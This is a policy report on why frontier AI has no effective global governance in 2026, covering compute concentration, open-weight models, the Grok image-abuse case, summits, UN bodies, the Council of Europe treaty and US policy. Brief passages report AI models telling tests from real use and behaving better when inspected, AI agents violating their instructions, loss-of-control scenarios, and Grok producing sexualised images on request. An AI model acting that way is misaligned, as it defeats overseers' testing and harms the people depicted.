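# Why Frontier AI Has No Effective Global Governance in 2026

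## What is frontier AI, and what would governing it globally require?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as writing software, answering scientific questions and producing images, whereas older AI programs each did one job. The best-known frontier models are those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The group changes quickly, and a model that led the field in 2024 is ordinary by 2026.

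Governments took up frontier AI as a shared problem in November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In 2026, no international body can set rules for the companies that build these models, check that the companies follow them, or act when they do not. Current governance consists of national laws, declarations, scientific panels and companies' voluntary pledges. The reasons are partly political and partly related to how developers make and distribute the models.

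### Compute, weights and open-weight models

Developers train a model by running very large amounts of text, images and other data through a network of simple processing units, while an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units whenever the output is wrong. Those strengths are the model's weights. When training ends, the weights hold everything the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model with standard software and enough hardware.

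Training and running a model both take compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and software around them. Few organisations can afford enough of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that grew out of the Bletchley summit, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

Most leading American companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. Other developers publish open-weight models, which anyone with the hardware can download, run and alter. A panel of 40 experts set up by the United Nations General Assembly judged in its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) that the maker of a closed model has the most power to limit misuse, though still not enough, while the maker of an open-weight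 model has almost none, because other people can retrain it for malicious ends. The panel also recognized that many governments want open-weight models because sensitive data can stay in the country and no foreign supplier can cut off access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how the main jurisdictions treat open-weight models, found wide differences in developers' safety practices and no commonly adopted standards.

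When governments explain why frontier AI needs rules, they most often cite cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reported that criminals and state-associated hackers already use general-purpose AI, and that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. They also noted that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and judged that the systems of the time were not capable of this. Their evidence stops in December 2025, and models have become considerably more capable since. By July 2026, the United Nations panel pointed to growing evidence of AI agents violating their instructions.

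### Why national rules leave gaps

While a company is training a model in California, only American authorities, state or federal, can make it test, delay or abandon the model, and only if a law allows this. Once the model is online, people in most of the world can use it, and their governments can fine the company if it does business on their territory or have internet providers block the service. Neither step changes what the model can do for users in other countries, and a fraudster or hacker with access in one country can have victims in another.

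If the company then publishes the weights, the American government also loses most of its control over the model. Copies sit on computers in dozens of countries, and nobody can recall them. A government would have to act before publication to prevent this, so only the developer's home state could do it.

Knowledge is as unevenly distributed as legal authority. The UN panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. They depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit, so even a government with a good law may not know when someone has broken it.

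### Two states hold most of the computing power

Home states therefore matter a great deal, and there are very few of them. The UN panel reported that in 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers and China held 15%. Every other country, including all of Europe, shared the remaining 10%. American institutions produced 59 of that year's notable models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13.

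The United States and China host about nine-tenths of the computing power for training frontier models, so even a strict treaty signed by every other state would cover only about a tenth of it. If only one of the two accepted limits, the other could carry on with a substantial industry of its own.

The figures cover only the clusters that researchers know about, and they record where the machines are, which is not always where their owners are based. Other places also control things that both leading countries need. ASML in Europe makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in East Asia manufactures the chips. The panel put each firm's share of its market at 80% or more. This gives a few smaller players influence over how fast anyone can build new data centres, but much less over what developers do with the chips they already own.

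Private firms made 91% of the notable models of 2025. Those firms make most of the decisions about safeguards and about when a model is fit to release. An agreement between governments would therefore have to bind companies too, through each government's domestic law.

### Four tests

Effective governance of frontier AI would consist of rules that cover the states and firms that build it, bind them, allow others to check on them, and carry consequences when somebody breaks them. That gives four tests for any agreement:

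- Coverage: an agreement passes if it applies to the United States, China and their leading developers, and fails if its members are mostly countries with no frontier developers to regulate.
- Bindingness: a legal duty passes, and a pledge that a company or state may decline or abandon at will fails.
- Verification: an agreement passes if someone other than the developer can confirm that the developer is keeping it, and fails if outsiders have to take the developer's word.
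- Consequences: an agreement passes if a breach brings a penalty large enough to change behaviour, and fails if it brings only criticism.

The tests are independent of one another, and most existing arrangements pass one or two. An American executive order of June 2026 clearly fails the test of bindingness. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers may choose to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and that the order expressly rules out any compulsory licence. The order does concern the right companies, which many more formal documents do not.

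Verification is probably the hardest of the four. Drug and aircraft makers face independent testing to common standards. In AI, the UN panel found, companies largely design their own evaluations, government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, and assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Better access would not entirely solve this. Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to tell a test from real use, so an inspector may see better behaviour than the public will get. If rivals cannot check on each other, each has reason to suspect the other of cheating, which makes them less willing to sign anything binding.

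### The Grok case

In one episode from the past year, countries used their national powers on a global AI system. In late December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI available inside X, would undress people in photographs on request. According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's SpaceX just got sued over 3 million Grok AI images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, and that around 23,000 of them appeared to show children. Nobody has a confirmed count of the illegal images.

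Image abuse is far from the dangers that prompted the Bletchley summit, but one company's system, xAI's Grok, was harming people in many countries at once, and hardly anyone disagreed about the worst of the harm. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford University, quoted in PetaPixel's *UK Regulators Open Investigation into X’s Grok Amid Nudify Scandal* (2026), said that making child sexual abuse material is "flagrantly illegal, pretty much everywhere on Earth". In the United States, where little about technology policy is bipartisan, the Washington State Attorney General joined a group of 35 attorneys general from both parties in demanding that xAI do more.

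Southeast Asian governments moved first. Indonesia restricted access to Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia followed (Fortune, 2026). The Lowy Institute dated the Philippine ban to 15 January and noted that all three governments would restore the service only if it complied with their laws. Indonesia announced on 1 February that it would restore access after X gave it a written commitment, according to RTHK's *Indonesia to restore access to Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026). A national block limits who can use the tool inside the country, but it could not stop a user elsewhere from uploading an Indonesian woman's photograph.

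Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Under the Online Safety Act, it can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. Ofcom said the Act does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries see. Because the Act covers chatbots only in part, Ofcom also could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone Grok service, as opposed to Grok on X. In mid-October, Ofcom was still investigating whether X had broken the law.

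The EU has been no quicker. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January, limited to risks in the EU. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create, and to report on them every year. The investigation was still open in early December, when Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, pointed out that X had produced three of these reports without mentioning Grok. One of them classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The law is clearly binding, but verification failed because X chose which of its services to examine and then assessed them itself. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new prohibitions as much as it needs to enforce this law, and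 notes that the US administration is pressing it to enforce less.

Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law. According to Mondaq's *Who Is Responsible When AI Is Misused?*, the commissioner rejected the companies' argument that the users who typed the requests were responsible.

The United States had the most direct authority over xAI, and the action there came mainly from the states. On 16 January, California Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded under state law that the company stop (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). No state sued until November, when Virginia and Oregon did.

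X's response depended partly on national laws. According to DW, X said on 14 January that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that this applied to all users. But it promised to block the generation of such images only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok would still produce sexualised images of people even when told that those people had not consented.

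*Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*, published by Just Security, attributes the lack of joint action despite broad agreement more to missing mechanisms than to a lack of will. Regulators had no channel for a fast collective response to harm from AI. The nearest equivalent is a round-the-clock contact network under the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, but it serves only the treaty's members and only for police cooperation. Free speech law makes the United States a difficult partner on content, but it protects child abuse material no more than other countries' laws do, so it should not have been an obstacle here.

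This argument is persuasive for the images of children but less so for the much larger number of images of adults. National laws on a fake picture of a woman in a bikini differ, and X could use those differences to decide where to switch the feature off. Separate national pressure also had some effect. X changed its product within days of the first bans, and Ofcom persuaded xAI to restrict the standalone Grok service even though the regulator could not investigate the making of images there.

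A proposal in *Just Security* calls for a standing network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, that would share data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours. Agreements would oblige each member to respond as far as its own law allows. The network would speed up warnings, but it would not give Ofcom authority in Jakarta or give any regulator new penalties. It would also work best against a service like Grok, which its owner runs and can change or block under government pressure. If the same images had come from an open-weight model on people's own computers, X could have removed them from its platform, but no company could have shut the model down.

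## Which international agreements and bodies exist, and what can each one do?

Governments had been building international arrangements on AI for more than two years when the Grok scandal broke, but none of these arrangements gave anyone authority over xAI. Summits have produced joint declarations since 2023. The United Nations has a scientific panel on AI and a conference where its members discuss the technology. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, has written an AI treaty. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, has a code of conduct for AI developers. Nine countries and the EU run a network of institutes that test AI models.

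| Arrangement | Coverage | Bindingness | Verification | Consequences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI summits | Passes: the US and China both endorsed the Delhi declaration | Fails | Fails: no reporting | Fails |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Open to all 193 UN members, but with no rules to apply | Fails | Fails: no access to companies | Fails |
| Council of Europe convention | Partial: the US has signed, China is outside, and states choose how to treat companies | Would pass for states that ratify, but not in force | Weak: states report on themselves | Fails: no penalties |
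| G7 Hiroshima Process | Partial: China is outside the G7 | Fails | Weak: companies report on themselves | Fails |
| Network of AI institutes | Partial: the US is in, China is out | Fails | Partial: shared test methods, no right of access | Fails |

Only the first two include both the United States and China, and neither contains a duty that a government or company could break. The other three are more specific about what states or developers should do, but China belongs to none of them.

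### The summits, from Bletchley Park to Delhi

According to Time (2026), the AI summits began as a way for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to build or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. No later summit has come as close to setting a rule for frontier developers, although each company sets its own limits and can change them.

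France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025. Vice-President JD Vance complained there of "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States did not sign the closing statement. India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and let in 300,000 people, unlike the Bletchley summit, which was a closed meeting about risk. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers who attended the New Delhi summit, called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

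Brookings attributed the change of agenda to most countries' hope of using AI and their fear that cost, regulation or systems that don't suit them will shut them out. India was the first host from the Global South and presented itself as a bridge to those countries. Safety was still on the programme, where Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report* and several panels discussed testing, but it had much less effect on the text that governments endorsed.

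The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven themes, which it calls chakras: skills, access to AI for social purposes, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth. Most are linked to a specific document or resource. The signatories "take note" of a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other regions could copy, and a network linking scientific institutions. For security, they recognise a shared library of tools, benchmarks and good practices. The declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety", or mention cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. Dawn reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

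Newspapers gave different numbers of signatories, partly because the list kept growing. On 21 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 88 signatories, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The organisations were the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined within three days, bringing the official total to 89 countries and the two organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). An Indian government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), printed the same total in March. The copy on the website of India's embassy in Belgrade has only 89 names, counting the two organisations, because it includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala.

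The declaration uses "voluntary" ten times, at least once under each theme, and "non-binding" three times. This probably explains how India obtained an American signature a year after Paris, even as the head of the US delegation told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Brookings took the endorsement as a sign that Washington might accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new international bodies. India delayed publication to "maximise" the number of signatories, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*, but the delay does not seem to have weakened the text. A draft that EU governments received on 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), has the same ten uses of "voluntary" and differs from the final version only in small corrections. That draft had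 already been revised, so any bargaining over the wording must have happened earlier.

In *Voluntary pledges are more effective* (Das and Grover, 2026), S. Krishnan, the senior official in India's IT ministry who led work on the declaration, defended its voluntary approach. He argued that by signing, countries had expressed an intention to keep their pledges, and that keeping them is what matters. A promise that governments keep does more good than a treaty they ignore, but it is hard to test whether countries are keeping these pledges because the Delhi text does not require anyone to report on progress. A country that has only taken note of a charter has also promised very little. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

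### The United Nations: evidence without recommendations

In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies through Resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI collects evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a place to discuss it. Both grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on technology that UN members adopted in 2024.

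The panel's 40 members come from every region. Its co-chairs are Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize. According to Fudan University, the panel's job is to combine scattered research into a set of facts that every country can refer to. It works mainly from existing research and has no power to demand data from a company or examine an unreleased model.

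The panel also does not recommend policy. The UN Innovation Network's *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* describes its mandate as "strictly scientific, non-political", and the resolution says its reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works on the same principle. Governments that disagree about rules may still accept a common account of the facts, and they would be less likely to accept one from a body that also recommended policy. The AI panel could therefore report that companies largely design their own tests, but could not recommend that governments require independent audits.

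One reason to doubt the panel's independence is that governments, acting through the General Assembly, appointed its members. The United Nations says they serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government, company or institution. This rule is sensible, but it cannot guarantee that all 40 members will act independently.

The second is the co-chairs' public remarks. Bengio, in ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, said that commercial and geopolitical interests were largely dictating the speed and direction of AI, and called for a coordinated international approach. Ressa told UN News (2026) that no country could deal with the technology alone, that the UN could, and that the question was whether its members would act. Most scientists who study these risks would probably find these views unremarkable, but the remarks are about policy, and a government that opposes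 global governance could use them to argue that the panel has already chosen a side.

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part, along with companies, academics and civil society groups. It is one of the few meetings about AI where a country with no AI industry has a seat equal to those of the United States and China. At the launch of the panel's report, Secretary-General António Guterres said the Dialogue would "begin to turn science into shared action", according to the United Nations (2026).

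The Dialogue has few means of doing so. Its participants exchange views, and even if they all agreed on a rule, it would not bind anyone. General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, so states would still have to negotiate and ratify a treaty to make a rule binding. The second session is not until May 2027 in New York, and frontier AI can change a lot in ten months. The panel plans to publish another annual report before then. Guterres has also promised proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI. That may be the UN's most practical contribution, because few governments can assess the most capable models.

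### The Council of Europe convention

The only binding treaty on this list is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, which opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. States that join must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights and democratic processes. They must require transparency, establish who is responsible for harm, assess risks and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. The treaty mainly covers discrimination, surveillance and threats to democracy, and contains little about dangers specific to frontier models.

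The convention is not in force. Article 30 requires five ratifications, at least three of them by member states of the Council of Europe (Council of Europe, 2024). In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatures and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. Signing expresses support, but a state must ratify the convention to become a full party.

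The EU's ratification counts towards the five the treaty needs, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not itself a member. It signed on behalf of its 27 countries, none of which has signed separately. Fifteen member states have signed and could supply the three, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay have also signed, but together they could supply only one of the four missing ratifications. The treaty takes effect at least three months after the last required ratification, so if four suitable ones arrived by the end of December 2026, it would take effect by 1 April 2027.

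China cannot sign for now, because the treaty is open only to the Council's members, the EU and the outside states that helped to write it. Other states can join only after it enters into force, and only if every existing party agrees to their invitation.

Ratification is slow partly because of steps such as parliamentary votes, consultation between ministries and checks against existing law. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis appears in Portfolio's Hungarian article *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), calls the convention "expressive hard law". It has the form of a treaty, but for now it works mainly as a signal, and governments gain a reputation for supporting it without having to change much at home. Still, under the general law of treaties, a state that has signed should not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose, even before it ratifies.

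#### How the treaty treats companies

Private firms build nearly all frontier AI, so a treaty on it would have to cover them. The convention fully covers only public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other private activity, Article 3 requires each party to "address risks and impacts", but lets it choose between applying the convention's principles to companies and taking "other appropriate measures". Each party must declare its choice. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, as has the EU through its AI Act, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

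This was one of the main disputes in the negotiations, according to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which reconstructs them from interviews. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right for states to exempt them. The United States said it could accept binding rules only for public use of AI. Congress had not settled its own approach to regulating companies, and the Biden administration could not commit to rules abroad that it had no power to impose at home. Canada, Japan and Britain backed the Americans, and their model prevailed. The Commission won a requirement that each state declare what it will do about companies. Companies seem to have realized early on that they had little to fear. Their attendance at plenary meetings dropped considerably after the July 2023 draft, and American firms expected no new rules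 from the treaty.

A state that does nothing about private AI would be in breach, so Hoxtell somewhat overstates the outcome by describing it as an exemption for most private sector activity. The European Commission (2025) also reads the text as requiring states to act while letting them choose how. But "appropriate measures" could be almost anything, and a government could probably satisfy the clause with voluntary guidelines. Companies in the EU have to follow the AI Act with or without the convention, and US companies would notice little change even if the United States ratified it.

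The treaty also excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities should still respect international law. Hoxtell found that American negotiators wanted the treaty to cover national security, hoping this would keep out countries such as China, which would refuse such limits. EU governments had insisted on excluding national security from the AI Act, and the Commission had no mandate to negotiate on it.

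The third exclusion covers research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A company could therefore train an extremely capable model and run it in its own laboratory largely outside the treaty, even though some risks, such as agents violating their instructions, can arise before release. Parties should still share information, where appropriate, about risks found in research.

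#### Checking and enforcement

Each party must set up an independent body at home to oversee compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* points out that the Conference has no fixed meeting schedule and that, without a common template, a state can largely decide what its report contains. If parties disagree about the treaty, they negotiate. The treaty has no court and no penalties, and a party can leave with little more than three months' notice.

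Portfolio notes that the Conference would still interpret the treaty and could gradually build shared expectations about what a rights-based AI policy involves, which may give governments another reason to hesitate before ratifying.

The case for such a loose treaty is that a strict one would have had few members. Hoxtell reports that Germany, France and several other EU states, as well as the Commission, cared more about wide participation than about ambitious text. They gave up little by accepting weaker provisions, because the AI Act already bound them to more. Countries well outside Europe have also joined an earlier Council treaty, its convention on cybercrime. The AI convention is a framework that later agreements can supplement, so its members could one day add stricter rules for frontier models. But although the negotiators accepted weak provisions to attract many members, the treaty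 has only one party so far, two years after it opened for signature.

### Company reports and the network of institutes

The G7 and the institutes' network are more modest, and both deal with verification. In 2023 the G7 adopted a set of principles and a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, called the Hiroshima Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy body with 38 mostly rich member states, has run a reporting framework for the process since around the time of the Paris summit. Developers answer questions about how they manage their systems' risks, and anyone can read the answers. Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, evaluated the first answers and suggested improvements to the disclosures. A second version of the framework is under way and should include some of their suggestions.

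Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published answers, which the Delhi declaration does not allow. But joining is voluntary, and the developer is the only source for most of what it reports. X left Grok out of its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act even though that law is binding. A company with something to hide is unlikely to disclose more in a voluntary questionnaire.

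The network has the expertise to check such answers. Several countries founded government institutes after Bletchley to test advanced models, and in November 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In San Diego in December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), dropping the word "safety". The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new name to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and announced that Britain would coordinate the group. The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AISI, 2026).

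Members compare methods and try to agree on good ones. In July 2026 they issued guidance on automated evaluation, in which software gives a model many tasks and scores the results. The guidance covers topics such as deciding what a test is for and choosing suitable tests. Common methods are needed because the British and Japanese governments can't rely on each other's results if their institutes test the same model in different ways. Inspectors under any future treaty would also need methods that all sides accept. The science is still immature, and participants at Delhi discussed how quickly models outgrow existing tests.

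The members want different things from the network. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, promised to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there, as well as for good measurement science, according to its parent agency, NIST (2026). A government body can properly serve its own government, but the network is made up of such national agencies and has no independent inspectors who answer to all the members.

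The network of institutes cannot require a developer to hand over a model. Each institute depends on the access its own government can obtain, which in the United States is whatever early access a company agrees to give. If an institute found a dangerous capability before release, it could warn the developer, its own government and perhaps its partners abroad, but the network could not delay the release.

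## Why does the United States reject international rules, and what does it do instead?

The United States endorsed the Delhi declaration in February 2026, but the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government would accept nothing stronger: "We totally reject global governance of AI." Kratsios directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which published the speech as *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). President Trump repeated the message to Asia-Pacific leaders in November. Between the two speeches, an order from Trump's government led the American company Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models for every customer worldwide.

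### What Kratsios and Trump said

Kratsios argued that AI governance should serve the needs of particular people and so "must be local". He described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination", and complained that forums such as the UN's Global Dialogue maintain "a general atmosphere of fear". In his view, focusing on safety and "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He did favour rules for particular uses and sectors, and said the public would not trust AI without some framework to protect its interests.

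Kratsios offered other countries American technology instead of shared rules. Under the American AI Exports Program, federal lenders would help developing countries pay for the technology, Peace Corps volunteers would help them use it, and a separate initiative would fit those countries' own companies' products into American systems. American firms would also build data centres abroad. "They build it; it's yours," he said. He called this "real AI sovereignty", meaning that a country owns and uses the best technology available without trying to build all of it at home.

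Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term his administration has used for AI since September. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reported that he also called it the greatest technological change since the Industrial Revolution and stressed what it could do for growth.

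Trump accepts that AI has dangers but objects to other countries having a say in how the United States manages them. Brookings noted that his administration has also criticised multilateral organisations in general and has left several.

### Innovation, China and sovereignty

The administration argues that caution can hold back a useful technology. Kratsios cited nuclear power, which could have provided abundant energy but which, he said, the world left "unrealized" for decades. Rules also cost money, which burdens small companies more than large ones. But nuclear power lost public support partly because of the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, so stricter safety might have helped the industry. Kratsios also named lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to AI adoption in the United States. Rules for frontier AI could also be narrow. One bill in Congress would apply only to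 developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that few companies reach. The innovation argument works better against broad rules on everyday uses of AI than against rules for a few models.

The Trump administration argues that limits on AI would make the United States lose its lead over China. When Trump postponed an AI executive order on 21 May, he said he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). Limiting only American developers could well help Chinese ones, but an agreement that bound both countries would not, if both kept it. The administration has a serious point here, because nobody has a proven way to check whether they do. But that is a reason to demand inspection before signing, not to reject every rule in advance. A lead also does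 little to protect Americans from the misuse of American models.

On sovereignty, Kratsios was largely right about the existing bodies. Most are symbolic, but the United States helped make them so. Under President Biden, American negotiators pressed for the Council of Europe treaty to let each state decide how to treat private companies. Governments also choose whether to sign treaties, and Washington regularly accepts limits on trade, aviation and weapons in exchange for limits on other countries.

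Local control is also much less useful to countries that have no frontier developers. Kratsios said that more than three-quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms are outside the United States. As the Grok case showed, their governments have little say over what these companies do outside their borders. The sovereignty argument is strongest for the United States, which already has authority over most of the companies.

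### The campaign against state laws

Kratsios's "local" governance does not extend to American states. The administration wants one "minimally burdensome" national standard, and much of the technology industry agrees. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December panel where Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most and could drive some services out of some states. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replied that states had acted because Congress had not, and that they could test different approaches for Congress to build on.

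Schruers's association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The association also estimated that overriding state laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue. That figure depends on its assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

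Congress could override the states by passing a law, but it has refused so far. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to limit those laws through Executive Order 14365. An executive order instructs federal agencies but cannot repeal a state's law. This one directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous".

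A year later, the campaign had produced no court rulings, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no power to override them.

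Political pressure achieved more. The Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. In May, before any judge had ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one that mainly requires companies to give notice. In Utah, Fiefia's bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, and the bill failed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

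California and New York have kept their laws on frontier models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Illinois has added safety audits, and California passed laws in October 2026 to validate AI auditors, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

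These laws bind the companies that develop frontier AI, which no international agreement does, but their penalties are small. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, while Kratsios put the four largest American AI companies' planned infrastructure spending this year at nearly $700 billion. Neither California nor New York can stop a company from releasing a model.

A federal law may yet settle the dispute. In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the bill with the 10^26 threshold. It originally barred states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. Democrats won both houses of Congress that month, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,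 2026) reported that the party had not settled how to handle AI, and that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own powers.

### Voluntary testing and Executive Order 14409

The federal government's approach to frontier models relies on companies' consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American member of the international network of institutes, has testing agreements with five developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated their agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI can evaluate models before and after release, and companies may supply versions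 with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing such a version shows what the model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards.

Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the May agreements a sharp change for a White House that had put speed first. In April, Anthropic had announced that it would release its Mythos model only to selected partners, to give them time to repair their systems, because the model was so good at finding software flaws.

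Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). He signed it on 2 June as Executive Order 14409. The final version asks companies for 30 days of early access, down from 90 in earlier drafts (Washington Technology, *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month*, 2026).

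The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up the following process:

1. Federal agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main electronic spying agency, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
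3. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

This section of the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. The order considers only hacking ability, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the voluntary process would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, if the government defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days were too short to find the risks.

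The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and has kept it secret. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026) relays an Axios report, based on three people connected to the order, that the framework covers closed models and exempts open ones. That exemption is a large gap, because early testing is most useful for open models, which nobody can recall after release.

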